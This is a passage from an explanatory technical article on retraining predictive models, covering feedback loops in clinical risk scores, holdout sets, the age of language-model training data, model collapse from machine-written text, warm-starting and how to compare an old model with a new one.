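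Liley and colleagues warned that simply replacing version 3 with version 4 could underestimate some people's risk and divert care from them. Ideally, a doctor would see version 3's score, act on it, and only then see version 4's score, which estimates the risk that remains. That is impractical, so they proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores. For the frail patients in the example, doctors would see 40% rather than 10%. The researchers say this method mildly reduces AUROC and calibration.

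The remedy is easy to apply and leaves nobody without a score, but it corrects only scores that are too low. If better treatment makes a group of patients safer, version 3 will still give them the old, higher risk, and doctors will spend time on people who no longer need it. Adding versions 5 and 6 in the same way could only raise scores further. Nobody has measured the danger the remedy guards against, because Scotland has no comparable group of patients whose doctors couldn't see a score.

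### A simulation in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the loop with the records of 130,000 intensive care patients from New York and Boston. For their main test of retraining, they divided the Boston database MIMIC-IV into ten periods and predicted deaths as follows:

1. Train a model on one period and set its cut-off so that it flags 90% of the patients who die.
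2. Apply it to the next period. Among the deaths it correctly flags, change a fixed share from "died" to "survived".
3. Among the survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, change 1% to "died". This represents patients whom staff neglect because the model rated them as safe.
4. Retrain on the altered records, set the cut-off again and repeat.

The share in step 2 was 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75%. It depends on how often doctors act on a correct warning and how often their action works. A share of 5% could mean that doctors act on half of the correct warnings and save a tenth of those patients.

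Even at 5%, a single retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74, compared with a run in which nobody acted on the model. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a loss of 39%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the published version of the study. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the loop.

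How much of the damage came from successful treatment is harder to determine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. The model flags 90 of them, so successful treatment of 5% turns four or five deaths into survivals. The model also leaves 396 of the 900 survivors unflagged, and if neglect turns 1% of those into deaths, that adds about four. At the lowest rate, neglect therefore alters almost as many records as successful treatment. The added deaths are also among the patients who look safest, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more survivors to reach them.

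Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impaired models even without neglect, but the 39% figure includes neglect. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell by 20% when treatment prevented 5% of the flagged deaths and by 31% when it prevented half of them. If prevented deaths were the main cause, the difference between the two would probably be much larger. The simulation also keeps earlier altered outcomes in the records it uses to evaluate a model, so a patient whom the model correctly flagged and a doctor saved can count as a false alarm. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from correct flags that helped doctors save patients.

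Two repairs to the training data each recovered most of the loss in the area under the precision-recall curve, but neither restored specificity. One gave the model an extra input recording whether a doctor had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, and models relied too heavily on it. The other removed patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, which made deaths even rarer in the training data. Boosted trees also lost performance, but less than a simpler linear model did.

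A model can also damage the data for a different model. In another simulation, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. A new model for predicting deaths then had 8% to 15% less specificity than one trained on unaltered records. At the lowest rate, using the kidney model had prevented only 18 of 1,074 deaths in the training data. An 8% loss seems large for so few changed records, so chance may have contributed.

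### When the prediction makes itself true

Acting on a prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. After retraining on data that includes these deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance of survival.

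By the usual measures, the new model is better than the old one, because it predicts no survivors and there are none. If ECMO improves and could now save some of these patients, further retraining won't show this, since the records contain no recent transplant patients who received ECMO. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) mentions a similar risk in lending, where a bank charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

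When extra help for high-risk people makes a prediction look wrong, someone has to find out what happens to such people without that help. The opposite check is needed when refusing treatment makes a prediction come true, because someone then has to find out what happens to such people when they are treated.

### Evidence from systems in use

A backtest on records from before the model was in use can't reveal the feedback loop, because replaying old records doesn't change anyone's treatment. Evidence has to come from live systems, and such evidence is scarce.

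*Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about detecting card fraud at the payment company Stripe, describes putting a retrained model into production with "terrible" results. Customers complained, and the model performed worse than the validation data had suggested. It had learned only from payments that the old model let through, because nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. According to the talk's PyData abstract, this biases the new model towards the fraud that its predecessor missed. It can then fail to recognise the fraud that its predecessor used to catch. The talk is a practitioner's account rather than a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is hard to doubt.

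Medical evidence is weaker. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, a 2026 study, tracked a model that predicts deaths after surgery in live use and recorded some of the clinicians' responses. The model's AUROC was modestly lower in live use than in the original data. But the original data included outpatients as well as inpatients, while the live system covered only inpatients, so the clinicians' actions may not have caused the drop. A lower death rate after a model goes live can also have other causes, such as better surgery.

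### Can retraining find the best model?

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases in which a model changes the data it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case where this is intended, in which American school districts use predictions to identify students who may not graduate and help them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) ask whether it converges on the model with the lowest error on the data that the model itself brings about.

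In their simplest case, the model is a single forecast θ, and the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast affects both the average outcome, μ_0 + μθ, and the standard deviation, σ_0 + σθ. If only the average responds to the forecast, and by less than one for one, retraining reaches the best forecast. If the spread responds too, retraining settles on a forecast whose error is higher than the lowest possible error by a fraction of

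σ²/(1 − μ)².

Suppose a model forecasts θ, and the outcome then has an average of 10 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 1 + 0.5θ. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 20, where the average outcome is also 20. The standard deviation is then 11, so the mean squared error is 121. A forecast of 9 is too low by 5.5 on average, but it reduces the standard deviation to 5.5, so the mean squared error is 5.5² + 5.5² = 60.5, half as much. Retraining doesn't settle on 9 because each round fits the existing data without accounting for how the new forecast will change later outcomes.

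The best forecast in this sense is not always the one people should want. A hospital score's error could fall because using the score made outcomes more predictable, whether or not patients did better.

Sampling error also keeps the forecast moving around the point where it would otherwise settle, especially when samples are small. If each round uses N new records and only the average responds to the forecast, the forecast's expected squared distance from that point approaches σ_0²/[N(1 − μ²)]. Without feedback (μ = 0), this is ordinary sampling error. With μ = 0.9, it is about five times as large, because each chance error affects the data for the next round.

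Kabra and Patel prove that a penalty for moving away from the previous model removes this extra error if the penalty grows over time. Collecting more data in each round also works. A different penalty, which pulls the forecast towards zero, can correct the problem with the spread. But setting it correctly requires knowing how the model changes the data, which is usually unknown.

The result of one retraining also gives little information about where repeated retraining will lead. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) tests this in a partly simulated example in which a school gives more support to students whom a model predicts will do badly. A 95% confidence region from a single retraining contained the correct value for that round about as often as it should, but it contained the value on which repeated retraining would eventually settle much less often.

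### Holding some people out

The most direct remedy is to choose some people at random, give them no score, and train the next model on what happens to them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how many people this takes. With N people in total and n held out, the expected cost is

k_1 n + k_2(n)(N − n).

Here k_1 is the average cost for someone without a score, and k_2(n) is the average cost for someone scored by a model trained on n people. Holding out more people leaves more without a score but makes the next model more accurate for everyone else.

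They apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model refitted every five years, the best holdout group is about 10,300 of 400,000 women, or 2.6%. A second method gives about 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size isn't critical. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the held-out women over five years.

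The burden is proportionally smaller in larger populations. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, as the population grows, the total burden of using holdout groups can grow more slowly than that of either never updating the model or updating it naively. The proof assumes that the underlying risks keep drifting and that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes.

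The ethical objection to holding women out is that some will develop pre-eclampsia that using a score might have prevented. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that the alternatives give everyone a less accurate score, so refusing to hold anyone out can do more harm. Their argument is reasonable where ordinary care is good and the score improves it a little. They accept that it fails where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable.

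A hospital can't avoid the problem by training on patients who had a score but received no extra help. Suppose nurses can visit only half of the frail patients, and doctors send them to the half with a 60% risk, leaving out the half with a 20% risk. A model trained on the unvisited patients learns a risk of 20%, although the average for all frail patients would be 40% without visits. The hospital has to choose the holdout group at random, and even then doctors may apply what they have learned from the score to patients who don't have one.

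Payment companies can do something similar with single transactions. In the Stripe talk's example, the system lets through a random 5% of the payments it would normally block and counts each of them 20 times. If 4,000 of these payments prove fraudulent, the model has identified about 80,000 fraudulent payments in total, but the company has let through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped.

### Recording and modelling what people did

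If a hospital won't withhold scores, it can record what its doctors do in response. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients whose care a prediction has affected. These records are useful for any later analysis, but they don't show whether a doctor who ordered a test after seeing a high score would have ordered it anyway.

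Causal modelling goes further by estimating each patient's risk under a stated treatment. For the frail patients, such a model would give two figures, 40% without visits and 10% with them, and retraining wouldn't mix them up. Balcarcel and colleagues say these models ideally learn from randomised trials. When they learn from ordinary records, they depend on the assumption that the data include every important reason some patients got treatment and others didn't. This assumption can easily fail, because doctors often act on things nobody writes down.

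Liley and colleagues suggest measuring patients again after the intervention. If a score in January leads doctors to stop a risky drug, the February records show who stopped taking it, and the new model can learn from those records instead. They also consider fixing the response in advance, such as stopping the drug whenever the score exceeds 50%. This makes the score's effect easier to model, but it takes the decision away from doctors and may bring the score under medical device rules. They prefer both approaches to a holdout group, which they recommend when neither is possible.

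Hospitals can also test whether a score and the help it prompts benefit patients. They can give the score to some randomly chosen wards or hospitals and not to others, but such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) instead compares patients just above the cut-off for help with those just below it. Their risks are nearly the same, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the help. The method works even if the hospital updates the model and the cut-off along the way, and every patient still gets a score. But it is most informative about patients near the cut-off, while the loop does the most damage to predictions for patients far above it, who nearly all get help.

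## Newer text and newer language models

Developers of language models also replace old models with ones trained on newer data. Commercial releases are weak evidence of whether the newer text helps, because a new release usually also differs from the last in size, design and later training.

A test by Agarwal and Nenkova suggests how much those other changes can matter. Systems had to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets from 2019. A network built on GloVe, a set of word representations from 2014, had an F1 of 54.1 when trained on labelled tweets from 2014 and 63.0 when trained on tweets from 2018. Replacing GloVe with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, raised these scores to 77.8 and 80.0 respectively. The newest system scored about 26 points higher than the oldest, but when both systems used RoBERTa, the newer tweets added only about two points.

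With the model fixed, newer training data helped on average in all four of their tasks, whether or not the old model had decayed. These are the scores for RoBERTa:

| Task | Oldest data, tested on next period | Oldest data, tested on last period | Newest data, tested on last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
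| Subject of news articles | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The model trained on the newest data didn't always perform best. On tweets from 2018 and 2019, the model trained on 2016 tweets scored 0.7 and 0.6 points higher than the one trained on 2017 tweets, though gaps that small could be due to chance.

### The age of pretraining text

Those experiments varied the labelled examples used for fine-tuning, the short final training for a particular task. A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it predicts the next word across a huge collection of text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) varied only the age of that text. They trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), each on a different version of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The versions ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then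 fine-tuned each model on every available year of five tasks, drawn from news, Twitter and science, and tested it on every year.

Each year between the pretraining text and the test data lowered performance by 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.84 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data. A three-year gap in pretraining would therefore lower performance by little more than a point, but fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test data didn't make up for that loss. In models with 20 million parameters, the pretraining gap had almost no effect.

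The 2022 model also did worse than earlier models on tests from the Obama years, though the loss was less steep than for an old model on new tests. So a benchmark's age can bias a comparison between an old model and a new one.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same asymmetry with more recent text. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Every model learned from the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

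L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of some years' text being harder to predict. The remaining difference grew smoothly with the number of years between the model and the text, and it was larger when the model was older than the text.

They also compared pretraining on all text up to a given year with pretraining on only the last five years. On general web text and medical papers, models pretrained on the five-year window usually predicted the following year's text better. On papers from arXiv, an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, neither choice had a clear advantage.

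In the medical backtests, keeping old records helped mostly because it gave the models more data. Old text doesn't have that advantage here, because the web holds far more text than these models could use and both sets of models trained on the same amount. It could help only by containing something that recent text lacked. On arXiv, models trained on old text still did about as well as those trained on recent text, which suggests that old text sometimes does contain something extra.

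Newer data helped more consistently when labelled examples were scarce. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. With the same number of examples, drawing them only from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's data in every year they tested, by an average of 2.63 points.

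### Do newer snapshots of the web give better models?

Most of these collections come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes large snapshots of the web. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes how the company built a public training set, directly compares these snapshots. For each of 96 snapshots, the researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens, then tested them on general benchmarks.

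Models trained on the last few crawls performed well, but performance hadn't improved steadily across earlier crawls. Some crawls produced far worse models than others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They checked whether the most common web addresses had changed and whether benchmark questions had leaked into some crawls, but neither check was conclusive.

One possible reason is that a crawl's date is a poor guide to its contents. In 2017, Common Crawl began collecting pages linked from a much longer list of popular sites. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct hosts doubled that year in one collection and tripled in two others. A model trained on the 2017 crawls therefore differs from its predecessor partly because the web had changed and partly because the crawler visited different sites.

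Removing duplicate pages can also lower the quality of an old web crawl. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), researchers first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest and working backwards. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. They then trained one model on the remaining text from a 2013 crawl and another on the text they had removed from it, after removing duplicates within that text. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

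Good pages probably stay online and appear in many crawls, so removing everything that reappears later from an old crawl leaves mostly junk. Anyone who tested what was left would wrongly conclude that old text is worthless. Removing duplicates only within each crawl worked better.

### Continuing to train on new text

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers may prefer to continue training the old one. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of such updates. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated them with each of the next 113 web crawls, up to July 2024. Some runs used only the newest crawl for each update. Others used replay, which mixes in text from earlier crawls. For comparison, the researchers retrained a model from scratch about every two years.

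The table gives the difference in log perplexity relative to a model trained from scratch on all the crawls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A difference of 0.1 means perplexity is about 10% higher. "Current" text comes from about the same time as the latest update.

| Test text | New text only | Half new, half old | Equal share from every crawl | Retrained every two years |
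|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, current | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Web pages, older | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Stack Overflow answers, current | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manual, current | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics answers, current | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manual, current | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

(The updated models had twice as many training tokens in total as the reference model, which may be why some of their figures are below zero. The first three columns are comparable with one another.)

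Models updated only on new text did best on current web pages but forgot much of what they had learned about older pages. Replaying old text during training prevented nearly all of this forgetting. An even mix of new and old text was the best compromise, because giving every crawl an equal share meant that the newest crawl's share shrank as more crawls were added.

The best mix of old and new text depended on the subject. PyTorch is a programming library released in 2016, so earlier text contains nothing about it, and replaying older text made predictions worse. NumPy dates from 1995 and appears most in the early crawls. Models updated only on new text got better at predicting NumPy's manual until 2016, then got worse with further updates until 2024.

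Mathematics is a more striking case because the test answers were current, yet crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for predicting them, perhaps because later crawls contained a smaller share of mathematical pages. Similarly, in half-lives estimated from Reddit forums, text about history kept its value far longer than text about hockey.

Continued training also took less compute. The best replay run matched or beat the models retrained from scratch on nearly every measure of web text, using 440 billion tokens in total compared with their 1.16 trillion. On a set of 22 general tests, though, the model trained from scratch scored slightly higher, at 50.6. The final model updated with half old text scored 50.1, and the one updated only on new text scored 49.6.

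### Why the newest events are thinly covered

People keep writing about an event for years, so a new model's training data contain only the earliest text about recent events. Suppose an election produces 100 web pages in its first month and 20 more in each of the next 60 months, or 1,300 in all. A model whose data end after the first month has 8% of those pages. A model retrained a year later has 340 of them, or 26%, so it can answer questions about the election much better, even though the election took place before both cutoffs.

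A new crawl can also contain old text, because it revisits many web addresses from earlier crawls. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30% to 40% of the addresses in the 2024 and 2025 crawls it used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The content at the remaining addresses may or may not have changed.

A developer's stated cutoff, the date when data collection ended, can therefore be later than the period a model knows well. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated an "effective" cutoff by testing which dated version of a source, such as Wikipedia, a model matched best. This effective cutoff often differed greatly from the stated one and varied between sources within the same model. Li and colleagues saw a similar lag. Their models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best after being updated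 on crawls from years later, even without replay.

The gap is sometimes small. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested Grok-4, a model from xAI, on events from 2021 onwards. Its accuracy stayed about the same for events up to late 2024, then fell just as it began to refuse more questions, so its knowledge seems to end fairly sharply.

The performance of more recent models still varies with the age of the subject, but not always in the same direction. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from 2026. On questions about news from 2007 to 2020, both did better on the later years. When predicting which papers a scientific article cites, both did worse on the later years, up to 2025. Thin coverage of recent years in the training data could explain the decline in citation prediction, though the task may also have become harder. It can't explain the news result, since even the latest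 of those stories was several years old.

### Machine-written text

Since late 2022, a growing share of new web text has come from language models, so they too alter the data their successors train on. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones leads to "model collapse", in which the models first stop producing rare things and eventually produce nonsense. The effect was strong when each round replaced all the original data, but much weaker when a tenth of it remained.

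When each model's output replaces the data it learned from, errors accumulate, even if the model learns only a single number. Suppose a model estimates the average length of a sentence from n real sentences. Its expected squared error is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of sentence length. It then writes n sentences with the estimated average and the same standard deviation, and the next model learns only from those. Each new model adds another random error of the same expected size, so the expected squared error reaches 10σ²/n by the tenth model and keeps growing.

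Now suppose that every round keeps all the earlier sentences and adds n new ones. In round k, the new sentences are only one part in k of the data, so their chance error changes the average by only 1/k as much. The expected squared error after k rounds is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which is 1.55σ²/n after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for linear regression in 2024, and argued that accumulation is the more realistic case because the old web doesn't vanish when new pages appear.

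Accumulation prevents the collapse, but in this example every retrained model is still worse than the first, which learned only from real sentences. Machine-written sentences carry no new information about real ones. Training on text from the real web is less harmful than this, because people keep adding their own writing and tend to publish the better outputs they get from a model.

So far, studies of real web data have found plenty of machine-written text but little evidence of harm. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in web crawls and found that their rate was steady until early 2023, then rose steeply. Models trained on the crawls with the most of these phrases were among the strongest. Those crawls may have been better for other reasons, so this doesn't show that machine-written text helped, but any harm was too small to show in the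 results. The researchers warned that the same might not hold for much larger training runs. Thomas and colleagues ran an automatic detector on two collections that extend to 2024 and 2025, and also found that machine-written text stayed flat before ChatGPT and rose sharply afterwards.

Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a training set, Nemotron-CC, partly by having a language model rephrase web pages. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on its best part scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than models trained on DCLM, an earlier web collection. The new set also used better filters, so rephrasing can't explain the whole gain. Still, training data that includes machine-rewritten pages can clearly produce a better model. The facts in a rewritten page still come from a person's writing, unlike those in the text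 used in the collapse experiments.

Web crawls can also pick up deliberate nonsense. Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of two crawls in the FineWeb dataset, which together contain more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from one such maze in those crawls, and one of them ended up in FineWeb. The dataset's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 443 million is harmless, but the case shows that filters for surface quality don't reliably catch fluent nonsense.

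### Right answers that an update makes wrong

A model's average score can rise even when it gets some questions wrong that it used to get right. Öncel and colleagues measured this in six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on educational web pages collected after its cutoff, and tested it before and after this update on questions drawn from daily news. The table gives the results for true-or-false questions as shares of all questions, separately for news from before and after the model's original cutoff.

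| Model | Before cutoff, wrong to right | Before cutoff, right to wrong | After cutoff, wrong to right | After cutoff, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

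Even OLMo 2 7B, which gained the most correct answers, lost correct answers on 9.3% of the older questions. The smallest Llama model lost more correct answers than it gained on both old and new events, so its older version did better on these questions. Llama 3.1 8B gained and lost almost the same number of correct answers on old events.

Some of these changes come from guessing. If an update made a model guess again on 40% of true-or-false questions, about 10% of all questions would change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, even if the model had learned and forgotten nothing. Lucky guesses are less likely on multiple-choice questions, where Llama 3.1 8B went from right to wrong on 3.7% of the older questions and from wrong to right on 4.8%.

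Not all of the gain came from having read about the events in question, either. The updates raised the average F1 by 0.043 on events after the original cutoff, and by 0.028 on news published after the last of the new training text, which the training data could not have covered. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised articles. It also suggests that much of the improvement came from newer background knowledge or from more skill at this kind of question.

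Updates that corrected more answers also tended to make more answers wrong. Across 191 combinations of models and training settings, the share of answers lost was roughly 0.6 times the share gained, plus 2.5 percentage points. An update that corrected 20% of the answers would typically make another 14.5% wrong. About 82% of the combinations still gained more than they lost, but none gained many correct answers while losing almost none.

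The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, was the most effective control. At very low rates the models learned little. At the highest rates, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B lost more answers than they gained. Net gains were largest at intermediate rates, around 0.00001 to 0.00005. Adding more new text helped less than adjusting the learning rate. Expanding the data from 6 billion carefully selected tokens to 40 billion less carefully selected ones made no difference for two of the three models tested, and performance levelled off within the first third of training.

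The models mostly kept their general abilities. Average accuracy on 13 standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. However, the OLMo models, which had learned the most about the news, lost up to 0.06 on a test of common sense. Revisited pages probably helped preserve general abilities, since they act as a form of replay. An update made entirely of unfamiliar text might do more damage.

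Developers can also limit the harm by making an update easy to undo. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so if the updated model is worse, the developer can remove the extra weights to restore the old one. On the news questions, LoRA matched full training when the set of extra weights was large enough.

The six models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to them. The models with the most original training relative to their size tended to gain least from an update, though Llama 3.1 8B was an exception.

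## Deciding between the old model and the new one

When a language model or any other model is retrained, some of the changes in its answers are due to chance. Most training involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights or the order of the training records. Repeating the training with different choices gives a different model, even on the same data.

### Luck between training runs

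Two models that each correctly classify 90% of test patients can disagree on up to 20% of them, so equal scores on one group of patients don't guarantee equal scores on another. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, because the training data and the test don't determine which of many equally good models the training will produce. In one of their cases, models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random choices made during training. They scored about the same on a standard test, but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. An old model that has already worked well through a change of cameras has therefore been tested in a way that its replacement hasn't.

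The old model can also be better than a typical new one by chance. Suppose a hospital originally trained 20 models on the same data and kept the best. If their true AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.005 and the hospital could measure them exactly, the best would be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.009, above the average. A year later, naive retraining produces one new model. Even if newer data raise the average AUROC on current patients by 0.005, the new model will beat the old one only about 22% of the time, provided that the old model has kept its lead over the other 19.

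The hospital has to pick its best model from imperfect test scores. If all 20 models were equally good and their scores differed only because of which patients happened to be in the test, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the top model would still be expected to score 0.009 above average. That lead would disappear on new patients. If the models also differed in real performance, with the same standard deviation, the top model's expected lead would be 0.013, and about half of it would be real.

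The hospital can find out by testing all 20 models on a second group of patients and checking whether the same ones do well again. To compare old and new data fairly, it should also train 20 models on the new data, the same number as on the old, choose one using one group of patients, and compare it with the old model on another group.

### Starting from the old weights

Continuing to train the old model seems to avoid some of this luck, and it saves computing time. But it can produce a worse model than a fresh start on the same data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a set of images until they stopped improving, then on the whole set. They compared these warm-started networks with others that trained on the whole set from random weights. Accuracy on held-out images, in percent, was as follows:

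| Images | Model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ResNet | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | ResNet | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Plain network | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 |

Drift can't explain the drop in performance, because both halves of the data were random samples of the same images. Forgetting the first half can't explain it either, because the second round of training included that half, and the ResNets fitted the full training data equally well from either starting point. Logistic regression's performance barely dropped, as expected, because its error has a single lowest point that training can reach from anywhere.

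Even a few passes through the first half of the images harmed the network. When the rest of the images arrived, they produced much larger corrections to the weights than the familiar ones did, so the network learned from the two halves unequally. Ash and Adams's remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every old weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident while mostly preserving its answers, so familiar images produce larger corrections again.

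Those experiments used a fixed learning rate and no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which is unusual in practice. Ash and Adams found higher learning rates that closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment and closed the gap by restarting the learning-rate schedule when the rest of the data arrived. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that this might work because features a network has already learned may be harder to overwrite than random weights.

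The benefit of partial resets varies. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), shrink and perturb sometimes beat a fresh start in a large image network, VGG-16, but helped smaller networks only marginally. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the smallest change to each layer's weights that lets the layer stretch its input equally in every direction, a property of good random starting weights. After a warm start on a tenth of the data, this method beat the others on two of three image tasks.

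In contrast, Han and colleagues found that the longer they trained a small language model on its first collection of text, the worse it did after training on a second, larger one. Starting again from random weights was even worse, because it discarded useful knowledge. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that GPT-style models gradually become less able to learn, but the effect was weaker with 314 million parameters than with 5 million. This fits the web-crawl experiment in the last section, in which continued training on a mix of old and new text nearly matched a fresh start.

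A team that has the resources to try both methods should do so. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026), which repeatedly retrained networks as simulated data accumulated, found that the best way to continue training depended on the task. It recommends a small trial before the main run.

### Comparisons that mislead

Suppose a hospital trained its old model on records from 2016 and 2017. It now pools the records from 2016 to 2018, sets aside a random fifth for testing and trains a new model on the rest. About two thirds of the test patients were in the old model's training data, which inflates its score. The new model wasn't trained on any of the test patients, but it was trained on others who came in the same weeks, during the same outbreaks, which inflates its score too. The result could favour either model, and it is weak evidence of which will do better in 2019.

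Splitting the data by date doesn't help if the hospital then tests the new model on patients from the period the model was trained on. In the medical backtests by Zhou and colleagues, this mistake would have made training on the recent window look as good as training on the full history, or slightly better, on three of the tasks where it soon did worse.

Immature labels can make a bad new model look good because the test contains the same error as the training data. In the earlier advertising example, an old model trained on complete outcomes correctly predicts a purchase rate of 10%, and a new one trained on day-old clicks predicts 5%. These are their log losses (lower is better) on the same clicks:

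| When the test takes place | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| One day after the clicks | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| One month after the clicks | 0.325 | 0.346 |

An advertiser who tested the models after one day would replace a correct model with one that predicts half the true rate.

### A sound test

The most informative test is a strict backtest that repeats the actual decision at several past dates. At each date, the hospital compares a newly trained model with the one then in use, on the patients who came next. Zanotti's study of retail forecasts, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, moves the starting date forward one day or one week at a time over about a year, so that no single season dominates the result.

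The hospital should analyse the difference between the two models patient by patient. Suppose each model's squared error varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.95 because the same patients are hard for both. With n patients, the standard error of the average difference is

0.2 × √(2(1 − 0.95)/n).

For 10,000 patients, the standard error of the difference is 0.0006. Treating the two scores as if they came from different patients would drop the correlation from the formula and give 0.0028. If the new model's Brier score is better by 0.0015, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.0003 to 0.0027 with pairing and from −0.0040 to 0.0070 without it. Only the paired interval excludes zero and so shows that the new model is better.

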